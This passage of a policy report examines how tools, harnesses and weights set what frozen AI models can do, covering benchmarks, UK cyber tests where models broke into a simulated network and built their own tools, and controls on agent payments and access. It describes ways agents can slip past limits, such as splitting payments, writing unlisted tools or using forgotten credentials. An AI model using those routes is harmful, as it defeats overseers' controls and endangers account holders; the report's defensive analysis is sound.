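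The output could exceed 800,000 characters, so the researchers tried two ways of returning it. In one, the model received an outline and had to open the sections it wanted. In the other, it received the text directly, cut to 100,000 characters if it was longer.

| Model | Best score without tools | Simulator, outline | Simulator, direct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
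| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

With the outline, the simulator raised five models' scores by 15.0 to 41.5 points but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by 17.0 points. Gemini handled the chemistry well enough, since 47 of its 50 valid answers were right. But it typically used nine steps to open parts of the output, and in 117 of 200 runs it reached the step limit without answering. With direct text, it typically needed two such steps, reached the limit in only 57 runs and doubled its score. Its weights and the simulator were the same in both conditions.

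Raising the limit on returned text to 500,000 characters did not reliably help the three GPT models. On 37 questions with long outputs, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 each got two fewer right, while GPT-5.1 got three more. These differences are small enough to be chance, but GPT-5.4 had to read over twice as much text per question.

Even the models that improved overall lost some correct answers. With the outline, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 62 questions that it had missed without tools, but it missed 32 that it had answered correctly without them. Zhang and colleagues treat such losses as a downside of using tools, but some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a failed simulation can replace a lucky guess with a wrong answer.

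### Remedies that leave the weights alone

Letting a model search for tools, instead of listing them all at the start, saves tokens and can improve its choice of tools. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool collections, search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4 gained almost three times as many points, but even with search it scored lower than the newer Opus 4.5 did without it.

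Both of these are large models that search well. A weaker model may not find the right tool. In TheMCPCompany, GPT-5-mini scored 17 points lower when it had to search for tools than when it was given the right ones. Ghoshal and colleagues had a program pick the 20 most relevant tools for the model, but this only partly prevented accuracy from falling as the collection grew.

A model can keep long results out of its context by writing a program that calls the tools. If a manager asks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget, a model using ordinary calls requests each person's expenses separately and reads more than 2,000 entries. A program can add up the expenses and compare them with the budgets, so that the model reads only the names of the two or three people who overspent. This method cut Anthropic's average token use on complex research tasks by 37%. Accuracy rose less, from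 25.6% to 28.5% on one test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another. The method works only if the model can write a correct program, and Anthropic gives no results for small or open-weight models.

Better descriptions make tools easier for the model to use. When Anthropic added sample calls to its tool descriptions, accuracy in handling complicated arguments rose from 72% to 90%. Ghoshal and colleagues automated the rewriting with a program that runs a model on requests with known answers, looks for repeated mistakes and edits the instructions and tool descriptions to prevent them. For the two tools that list countries, it added a rule about which one to use for questions about investing. The table gives the share of fully correct calls.

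| Model | 124 business tools, original | 124 business tools, rewritten | 1,000 tools, original | 1,000 tools, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 66.8% | 58.2% | 63.6% |
| o3-mini | 67.3% | 82.7% | 51.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 85.2% | 62.4% | 73.6% |

GPT-4o mini, the oldest and weakest of the three, gained the most on the business tools and the least on the longer list. On the business tools, GPT-4o mini with rewritten descriptions came close to GPT-5 with the original ones. But the gains on the business tools required eight solved examples for each tool, four to learn from and four to check the result.

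Longer instructions help only a model that can follow them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that handle requests from simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. Removing the airline's rules from the prompt cut GPT-4o's success rate from 33% to 11%, but the older GPT-3.5 had gained almost nothing from the rules, and its rate fell only from 11% to 10%.

Older and smaller models can therefore benefit from these remedies, but mainly from those that reduce the model's work, such as a short list of tools, clear descriptions and results of manageable length. Search, outlines and programs give the model more to do, and a weak model may fail at the extra work.

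### Why one success does not establish reach

A task is within a model's reach only if the model completes it often enough, and a single success can't show that. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change orders or bookings. A program then checks whether the final state of the database is correct. The customer's request and the agent's tools stay the same in every trial of a task, but the wording of the conversation varies.

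GPT-4o completed an average of 61.2% of the shop's tasks in a single trial. The chance that it would complete the same task in all eight of eight trials was under 25%. To estimate this chance for a task with c successes in n trials, Yao and colleagues calculate the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain no failure:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. For example, if an agent succeeds in three of four trials on a task, three of the six possible pairs of trials contain only successes, so its estimated chance of succeeding twice is 50%. The published figure is the average over all tasks.

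If every task had a 61.2% chance of success, GPT-4o would complete all eight trials only about 2% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the model completes some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The average doesn't show which tasks are which, so someone who connects a model to a shop's order system needs to know the success rate for each kind of request.

Many of the failures involved valid tool calls. The shop's rules allow only one exchange per order, so the agent has to get the full list of items before calling the exchange tool. In one conversation, GPT-4o exchanged one item immediately and could no longer exchange the second.

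The 2024 scores don't describe current models, and *SEATauBench* (2026) notes that later versions of the test correct some of the shop and airline tasks. Researchers still use repeated trials, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for them because mistakes can accumulate over a long conversation.

The number of trials needed depends on the threshold θ. A model that succeeds 80% of the time has a 4.4% chance of succeeding 14 times in a row (0.8^14 = 0.044). An owner who sets θ at 0.8 therefore needs about 14 consecutive successes to be reasonably confident that the task is within the model's reach. A single successful run is compatible with a success rate of 30%.

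### Missing and repeated information

The tools that helped most in these experiments supplied something the model did not have and could not work out. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step, it wrote 140 times as much text, but its score rose only from 37% to 43%. With the water chemistry simulator, it scored 84%. By contrast, the program that displayed the photograph of the glove showed the agent an image it had already seen.

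An owner can check whether a tool helps, does harm or makes no difference by running the same tasks with and without it and comparing the answers one by one. The owner can also let the model call the tool but have the tool return an empty result. When Guo and colleagues did this with DeepEyesV2, its score on one test of detailed photographs went from 76.1% to 76.0%, so the tool's results had evidently contributed almost nothing on that test.

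A model can't send an email or move a robot by reasoning harder, so it still needs tools for those actions. A duplicate of one of these tools, however, mostly adds another description to read and another chance to choose the wrong tool.

A tool that is redundant for one model can be essential for another. A calculator helps a model that makes arithmetic errors much more than one that calculates reliably. A tool's value can also change over time, even if the model is frozen. A web search may mostly repeat information from the training data on the day those data end, but two years later the same search supplies information that the model lacks.

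## Better weights with the same tools, and the dispute over the main driver

Some researchers keep the tools fixed and change the model. Their results show how much capability an owner gives up by keeping old weights, and how much of it better tools could make up.

### Several models, one set of tools

*MCP-Bench* tested 20 models on the same 104 tasks in the same harness. One request is for a week of hiking and camping from Denver, with parks, weather, campsites and driving directions, but it doesn't name any tools. Each task also came with ten irrelevant servers, which added more than 100 tools. Qwen3 30B scored well above the older Llama 3.1 8B overall. Both had the same tools and could make up to 20 rounds of calls, so the gap in their scores comes from the models. But Qwen3 30B is also nearly four times as large, so part of the gap reflects size.

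*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 108 longer tasks with 604 tools from 32 applications. In one task, the agent collects students' homework from an email inbox, runs each program and enters a grade of 10 or 0 in the course software. A script checks the result. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 38.6% of the tasks, averaging about 20 rounds of tool calls per task. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the best open-weight model tested, completed 20.1%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

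A small difference in reliability can produce a gap of this size. If every task took 20 independent rounds and a single failure ruined it, the success rates per round would be:

```
Claude 4.5 Sonnet:   0.386^(1/20) = 0.954
DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp:   0.201^(1/20) = 0.923
```

Raising the success rate per round by three percentage points would nearly double the number of completed tasks. Real agents recover from some errors, so the true success rates per round are probably lower than these.

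Models sometimes fail even when every tool has worked. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tested models on 1,000 tasks with 36 real MCP servers. Several strong models called the tools successfully, then stopped too early or combined the results incorrectly. More tools would not prevent such errors, although a harness that prompts the model to check its answer might catch some.

Newer weights are not better at every job. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and has a year to make money from a vending machine. Over six runs, Claude Opus 5.5 finished with an average of $9,235, while the older Opus 5 finished with $11,182. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515.

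### OSWorld since 2024

Scores on OSWorld rose from under 12.2% in the original 2024 study to 38.1% for OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent and 74.7% for Grok 4.7 in the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues. The 2024 agents could already click anywhere on the screen and type anything, so greater access to the desktop explains little of this rise.

Better harnesses explain some of the rise in scores since 2024. Wang and colleagues' interface added between 2.9 and 12.9 points with the models unchanged. The largest of these gains is only about a fifth of the rise, though several such improvements could add up to more. Jia and colleagues' 2025 comparison better isolates the models' effect, because all six models ran in one harness with the same limit of 50 steps. Using only the screen, the models scored between 12.8% and 40.1%.

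The harness matters when comparing benchmark scores from different years. On WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, the best GPT-4 agent in the original study completed 14.41% of the tasks, according to Zhu and Cai. Albayaydh and colleagues report that another system reached 61.7% about 18 months later. That system used a harness specialized for business software, so the increase does not measure the effect of better weights alone.

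### Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute found a much sharper difference between models in a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute built it to test whether a model could break into a well-protected network without human help. Its earlier networks contained a weakness planted for models to find, but Zero Energy does not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

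| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that all three models were tested on the same network with their cyber safeguards disabled. The public versions have these safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. Twelve successes in twelve runs make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

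The budget still matters when comparing the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its failures show only that it could not succeed under the test's conditions. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though they had no login details. Attackers starting from outside the network would probably find the task harder.

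Both Astra models built or repaired tools of their own during the test. The institute had not seen this in its earlier networks. It could control what the models started with, but not what they made from it. When a model can write and run programs, better weights can also give it more tools.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found smaller differences on short challenges. In simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. In finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%. Small differences like these add up over a long task.

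GPT-6 Astra (52%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (51%) were almost equal at evasion. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders, so it didn't test whether the models could avoid detection by people.

### When the harness or the budget also changes

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organization RAND, describes a large improvement that could have more than one cause. RAND had given people hacking exercises and access to AI models from 2025. The models made no statistically significant difference, and people almost never solved the harder exercises. RAND then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The newer models may have been better at hacking, but Claude Code could also run commands and read the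 results itself, instead of advising a person who did the work.

Budgets can also distort comparisons. If testers stop every run early, a slow model may look incapable of the task. The AI Security Institute therefore suggests calculating the cost per success at several budgets. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most runs to succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

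Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results. Longer reasoning stopped helping as the context filled up, and the agents often could not identify which of their attempts had succeeded.

In some cases, an outside program seems to add more than better weights do. TravelPlanner tests whether a model can plan a trip that meets many conditions, such as a budget and a set number of days. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time, and stronger reasoning models reached about 10%. Combining reasoning models with programs that check plans and point out errors raised this to about 65% in the best case. These figures come from different studies, so they show only roughly how much each change contributed. The checking programs kept track of all the conditions together,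 which the models were particularly bad at.

### Three questions about a frozen model

The claim that infrastructure is the main driver of a frozen model's reach can mean several things. One is that infrastructure causes most of the change in reach over time. This is true by definition, because the weights are fixed and any change must come from something else, such as the tools, the harness, the price of computing or the environment. But this doesn't show how large the change is, or even whether reach has grown, since a site that blocks agents can reduce it.

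To send an email, a model needs both a tool that can send it and weights that can produce a valid request. Because both are necessary, neither can be credited with a separate share of the ability, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. When a model can already do a task another way, however, an experiment can measure how much a better tool adds. In TheMCPCompany, supplying the right tools instead of a browser added an average of 13.8 points.

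An owner considering replacing the model also needs to know how far it trails a newer one with the same tools. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* offers one answer from mid-2026. The institute tested open-weight and closed models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also tested them on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

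| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Result | Closed model's lead in release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Similar | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Similar | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Worse | 7 months |

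CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking abilities were similar to Opus 4.6's and below those of the strongest closed models. The UK institute thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not adapt the setup to bring out their best performance.

The older closed models cost more to run. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 70 runs of V4-Pro, though the extra runs wouldn't help if V4-Pro always got stuck at the same step.

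These figures compare models at the time of their release. A downloaded copy falls further behind as developers release better models. The AI Security Institute measures progress by how long a human expert needs for the security tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. Its previous estimate was every 8 months. If a leading model stayed frozen for a year while this trend continued, newer models would manage tasks this many times as long:

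```
doubling every 4.7 months:  2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9
doubling every 8 months:    2^(12/8)   ≈ 2.8
```

During that year, better tools might extend what the frozen model can do. But it would keep up with the newer models only if the tools helped it much more than they helped those models.

### Access or competence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that an AI system's power to change its environment matters most, not its intelligence. They point out that modern humans differ little biologically from ancient ones but have far more power because of their knowledge and technology. A frozen model resembles the human brain in that it can do more as the technology around it improves. The resemblance is incomplete, because a child today can spend years learning to use modern tools, while a frozen model has to rely on its training and the text in its input.

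Stein also stresses access, but gives it a narrower role. Tools define an agent's action space, but the difficulty of the goals it can pursue depends on the model, its context window and its memory. Stein's main concern is risk. For example, an agent that can only analyse data might deceive its user but cannot delete a database. This is a reason to pay close attention to tools, but it doesn't imply that they matter more than weights for completing work.

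Competence can also create access, which complicates the argument. The models in Zero Energy entered systems they had no login details for. Competence can also bring access lawfully, since a company is more likely to trust a reliable model with its payment account, and a model that is better at programming can build a missing connector.

A rival view is that a command line and a browser already reach most software, so the real limit is the agent's competence. The premise draws on Willison's argument that an agent with a full command line and unrestricted internet access has almost no need for MCP, but Willison was comparing ways to connect to services and did not draw this wider conclusion. The best evidence for the view comes from tests where models' results differed greatly even though all of them had very broad access. On OpenRUA's harder robot tasks, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded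 about three times as often as Claude Sonnet 5 with the same command line.

Those who emphasize infrastructure can reply that a command line can't operate an incubator that has no programming interface, spend money without an account or enter a shop that blocks agents. Purpose-built tools can also make up for weaker weights on some jobs. In TheMCPCompany, GPT-5-mini with the right tools scored almost as high as GPT-5 with a browser. The competence view is therefore strongest for open-ended work on an ordinary computer and weaker for physical work, tasks that need someone's permission and routine jobs where a person has already chosen the tools.

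### Do tools and weights multiply each other?

Zhu and Cai treat performance as a property of the whole system, but they don't propose a formula for how its parts combine. One simple possibility is that tools and weights multiply each other. Suppose that tools permit a share A of the tasks an owner cares about, and that the model completes a share C of the permitted tasks. The share it completes overall is A × C. In this invented example, new tools raise A from 30% to 60% and new weights raise C from 40% to 80%:

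| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old tools | 12% | 24% |
| New tools | 24% | 48% |

Either improvement adds 12 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so the credit each receives depends on their order, even though the final result is the same.

Tools that shorten a job the model can already do behave differently. Suppose a new tool cuts a task from 20 steps to 10, and new weights raise the success rate of each step from 92% to 96%:

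| | 92% per step | 96% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 19% | 44% |
| 10 steps | 43% | 66% |

The tool adds about 25 points with the old weights and 22 with the new ones. The gain is smaller with the new weights because they already prevent some of the errors that the tool prevents.

Tools tend to help weaker models more when the tools replace work that stronger models already do well, and to help stronger models more when the tools make new, difficult work possible. This helps explain why, in the tests by Dang and colleagues, the weaker GPT-4o mini gained more from tools on average but GPT-5 mini gained more on the agent tasks.

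### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues tried in 2023 to measure such improvements in a single unit, which they called compute-equivalent gain. Let s(C) be a model's score on a test after training with an amount of computing power C, and let s*(C) be its score after the same training plus an improvement such as a tool. The gain is

C′ / C, where s(C′) = s*(C)

C′ is the amount of training that would have produced the same score without the improvement. A gain of 5 means the improvement raised the score on that test as much as five times the training would have.

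In Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights and a calculator beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on arithmetic word problems. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. If both models had trained on the same amount of text, GPT-3 would have needed about 26 times as much computing power, so the calculator would have helped on those problems at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute. It might not help on a test without arithmetic.

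Compute-equivalent gain cannot settle the current dispute. The estimates describe models from 2023 and earlier. A more basic problem is that the gain is undefined for tasks that are impossible without a tool. No amount of training allows a model to send an email by itself, for example, so no value of C′ gives the same score. The measure works for a calculator because a larger model can learn to do more arithmetic without one.

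### When rivals and defenders have the same tools

A new tool is often worth less to a model's owner when competitors have it too. Andon Labs also ran three of its vending-machine models against each other at the same location. The table compares the models' average final balances in four of these competitions with their averages in six solo runs.

| Model | Alone | Competing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
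| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

The models and their task stayed the same, but customers could now buy from a rival. All three models were recent, and an older one might have lost more.

In many tasks, an unchanged model's success depends little on what other models can do. A model that can set an incubator's temperature can still do so after better models arrive. But when someone is working against the model, as in a price negotiation or an attack on a computer network, its chance of success also depends on what the other side can do. If both sides get the same new tools but the opponent also gets better weights, the unchanged model may win less often than before.

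Computer security is the clearest case. The AI Security Institute describes the months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organizations to use AI in their defences. A defender can use a newer model to find and repair a flaw before someone with an older model exploits it, but this protects only the organizations that install the repair. An attacker using an old model with a new tool could become less effective against well-maintained networks while still succeeding against neglected ones.

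## Limiting tools when released weights cannot be recalled

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a downloaded model cannot withdraw the copies. However, much of what those copies can do to other people goes through systems that someone else controls. A bank can stop a payment and a website can refuse a request, no matter how many copies exist. Several proposals would therefore limit tools and services instead of models.

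How much a limit on tools achieves depends on who operates it. Settings in the owner's harness can protect the owner from an agent's mistakes, but an owner who intends harm can switch them off. A check at the bank applies whether or not the owner intends harm.

### Logging in through an MCP server

Suppose Ben runs an old open-weight model at home and wants it to pay his bills through his bank's MCP server. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that MCP mainly relies on OAuth, an existing standard for giving a program limited access to an account. In outline, it works like this:

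1. Ben's harness contacts the bank, which refuses because the request has no access token.
2. Ben signs in on the bank's own page and approves particular permissions, such as viewing balances and paying bills.
3. The bank gives the harness a token that carries those permissions.
4. The harness attaches the token to each call, and the bank checks that the token is valid and covers the action.

If payments start going to an unknown company, the bank can cancel the token, so the next call fails. The bank can do this without knowing which model Ben uses. But the login shows only that Ben approved the access, not that he wants each payment. Zhu and Cai therefore conclude that MCP makes tools easier to connect but doesn't establish "trustworthy delegation".

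Many agents use long-lived API keys. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. Tokens that expire quickly reduce this risk. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession also reduces it, by making a token work only for a program that holds a matching secret.

### How many servers require a login

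Bloomberry (2026), a website that tracks companies' use of technology, searched 2 million companies for MCP servers at addresses of the form `mcp.company.com`. It had found 1,412 by February 2026 and reported that 38.7% required no authentication, so anyone could connect to them and list their tools.

The 38.7% covers only servers whose login method Bloomberry could determine, not all 1,412. Bloomberry doesn't say how many that was, but it listed 4,126 tools on servers without a login, at an average of 13.4 per server, which makes about 308 servers. If these were all the servers it found without a login, the 38.7% is a share of roughly 800 servers.

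A missing login is sometimes reasonable. A shop that lets anyone search its catalogue on its website has little reason to require a password from an agent doing the same. Bloomberry doesn't say how many of the servers offer only public data, but it found that 52% of their tools read data and 25% write data. It could not classify the rest. Some tool names are worrying, such as `create_transfer` at a financial technology company and `get_resumes` at a recruitment service. One call to a financial company's server returned what looked like account data, though it may have been test data. Other servers may also be unfinished test versions, and a server that lists `create_transfer` to everyone may still require a login before it moves any money.

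A service without logins cannot cut off one user's agent by suspending an account. It could limit how often each network address can call it, but Bloomberry found such rate limits on only 2.4% of servers. About half of the companies had no public API, so for many of them the MCP server may be their first interface for programs, and they may have little experience controlling access to one.

The developers of the main MCP software kits could make login requirements standard faster than thousands of separate companies could. Bloomberry found that 93% of servers already used the current method of sending MCP messages, and infers that most developers follow the kits' defaults. It expects a default login requirement to spread the same way. This may be too optimistic, because a login also requires somebody to manage accounts and permissions.

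### Identifying the agent as well as its user

When Ben's agent acts with his permission, it may look just like Ben in the bank's records. Alan Chan and co-authors have proposed giving agents their own identifiers, and Stein points to this idea for services that cannot easily tell agents from people. NIST also recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. The bank could then record that Ben's agent made a payment on his behalf, give the agent a lower spending limit than Ben, or cut off the agent without locking Ben out.

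This works best inside a company, which can issue the identifiers and refuse agents that lack one. But a consumer like Ben can give the agent his password, and the bank may then be unable to tell the agent from Ben. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. NIST adds that the secure method will also have to be easy, or people will keep sharing passwords.

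The bank also cannot learn anything reliable about the weights from an identifier unless someone it trusts has checked them. Ben could replace his model with another and keep the same credential.

### Asking a person to confirm

Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require human authentication for consequential actions such as large transfers or legal registrations. The bank might hold any payment above $100 until Ben confirms it with a fingerprint on his phone. The type and size of the action trigger the check, so the bank doesn't have to detect that an agent is involved.

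The limit has to apply to totals as well as single payments, because an agent could otherwise send $2,000 without confirmation by splitting it into 21 payments of about $95. A low limit creates more confirmation requests, and NIST warns that people who receive too many start approving them without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding users with login prompts. One remedy is to have the user approve a plan for the whole job in advance, so there are fewer interruptions.

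Asking Ben to confirm payments protects him against the model's mistakes or a stolen token. It does little to stop him from using the agent for fraud, since he would approve the payments himself. The bank needs its ordinary fraud checks to catch that.

### Permissions for each tool

Permissions can also limit what each tool does. Stein notes that Claude Code's settings, for example, can allow or block particular narrow tools and ask the user to review riskier general-purpose calls. These checks run on the user's side, as do those that Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentBound*. The researchers point out that many MCP servers run on the user's own computer with all the user's privileges. A server advertised as a map search tool could therefore read private files or send data to an attacker.

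AgentBound is modeled on Android's permission system, in which an app has to ask before it uses the camera. Each server gets a list of the files, network addresses and other resources it needs, and a separate program blocks access to everything else. A map server, for example, could contact Google Maps but not an attacker's address. Bühler and colleagues generated these lists automatically and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the lists correct without changes. The checks added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

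AgentBound cannot prevent misuse of actions the list allows. For example, an email server that is allowed to send messages can send a harmful one. AgentBound protects the user from a bad server, but it does not protect other people from the user, who can edit the list or run the server without AgentBound.

A limit built into a service or a machine is harder for its user to remove. Zhu and Cai suggest that a laboratory agent that has safety interlocks and can only follow approved procedures may deserve more trust than an agent that seems less consequential but has unrestricted network access and credentials. They propose widening an agent's permissions only where there is evidence that people can limit its authority, detect failures and recover from them.

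### Monitoring new tools

A regulator can only set limits on agent payments if it knows that agents are starting to make them. The UK AI Security Institute has been working with the Bank of England on a monitor based on Stein's count of public tools. If payment tools multiply, the authorities can interview the companies involved or ask them for usage data. The monitor can't limit payments itself, but it may give a regulator time to act.

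Many agents might withdraw money at the same moment, causing a bank run too fast for people to respond. Stein describes such risks as mostly theoretical. To watch for them, Stein proposes measuring agents' share of all transactions and whether their actions cluster in the same markets or at the same times. Banks and payment companies would have to supply much of this information.

A count of tools shows little about what people do with a browser or a command line, so Stein suggests also tracking published skills, which are more specific to particular jobs. Stein also warns that counting tools will stop being useful if agents build their own whenever they need them.

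### What the US and EU issued in 2026

In the United States, official work on agents has so far produced voluntary guidance and drafts. CAISI, part of NIST, began a program on agent standards in February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the program into industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary.

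In a draft published the same month, Booth and colleagues asked how companies should identify agents, limit their authority and record their actions. According to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the draft drew over 600 formal responses. Its first stage covers agents that companies run themselves and leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources". For a bank, a model that a stranger has downloaded belongs in that excluded group.

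In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down and notifying the government. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. This excludes cases where someone deliberately directs a downloaded model to do harm. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments due by December 18.

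The EU's binding rules apply mainly to AI systems and their providers, not to the services that agents call. The AI Act covers agents although it doesn't define the term, according to the law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026; RIA is the AI Act). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on August 2, along with a duty for interactive systems such as chatbots to tell users they are dealing with AI. The notice informs people but doesn't give a bank's software an identifier to check.

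The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* explains that a model's tool use can also affect whether the EU classes it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. It calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage". The developer of an open-weight model can assess the tools that exist at release, but the model may gain access to many others after the developer has lost control of the copies.

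### Where limits on tools fail

A downloaded model can write text, search the owner's files and run programs on the owner's computer without contacting any service, so nobody outside can refuse. Restrictions on new MCP servers don't affect this work, and deleting a server from a public directory doesn't remove copies that people have already installed.

General-purpose tools create a different problem, because the same command line can repair a website or attack one. Stein contrasts a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, whose risks are clear, with a browser, which can download either a file the user needs or malware. Banning browsers would stop much lawful work, and asking the user to review every click would make the agent nearly useless.

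Agents that write their own tools, as both Astra models did in Zero Energy, can get around a list of approved tools. But a program an agent writes still needs a valid token to move money from Ben's account. Removing one of the 18 tools for sending Gmail messages leaves 17 others, whereas Google can block all of them by refusing their requests. Authentication at the service is therefore more reliable than restricting tools, provided the agent can't steal a credential or break in. NIST warns that an agent may look for forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

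One service's refusal also achieves less when others offer the same tool. If five email companies each have a 90% chance of refusing a harmful agent, and decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

Stricter checks can stop more harm, but they also affect legitimate users. In an invented example, 100 of a million requests are harmful. A check stops 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of the others:

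```
harmful requests stopped:   100 × 90%      =    90
lawful requests stopped:    999,900 × 1%   = 9,999
```

The service stops about 111 lawful requests for every harmful one. Users may accept this if being stopped means a quick confirmation on a phone before a large payment. Closing their accounts would do much more harm, especially to people who rely on an agent because they find websites difficult to use.

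### Which actions a service can limit

The best place for a limit is a point that the action has to pass through and that the agent's owner doesn't control.

| Action | Who can refuse it | Main way around the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from a bank account or card | The bank or card company | Another means of payment, such as a cryptocurrency wallet |
| Change data in an online account | The company that runs the service | A person's shared or stolen login |
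| Run programs on a rented computer | The cloud company | Another provider or the owner's own computer |
| Hire a person | The marketplace or the worker | Another marketplace or a misleading job description |
| Operate a laboratory instrument | Whoever controls the instrument | Different equipment, or a driver with the limits removed |
| Write text or code on the owner's computer | Only the owner | No outside refusal to avoid |

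Identity checks on payments and safety limits on devices therefore still matter even if an old model becomes much easier to connect to tools. These controls work best where few substitutes exist and a wrong action would do serious damage. They work poorly for public information, since a model may find the same facts on another site or in a stored copy.

Some harmful projects combine actions from both ends of the table. A downloaded model can write a fraudulent letter or a hacking program without anyone's permission. But it still has to get past a bank's checks to collect the money, or past a network's defences to enter someone else's network.
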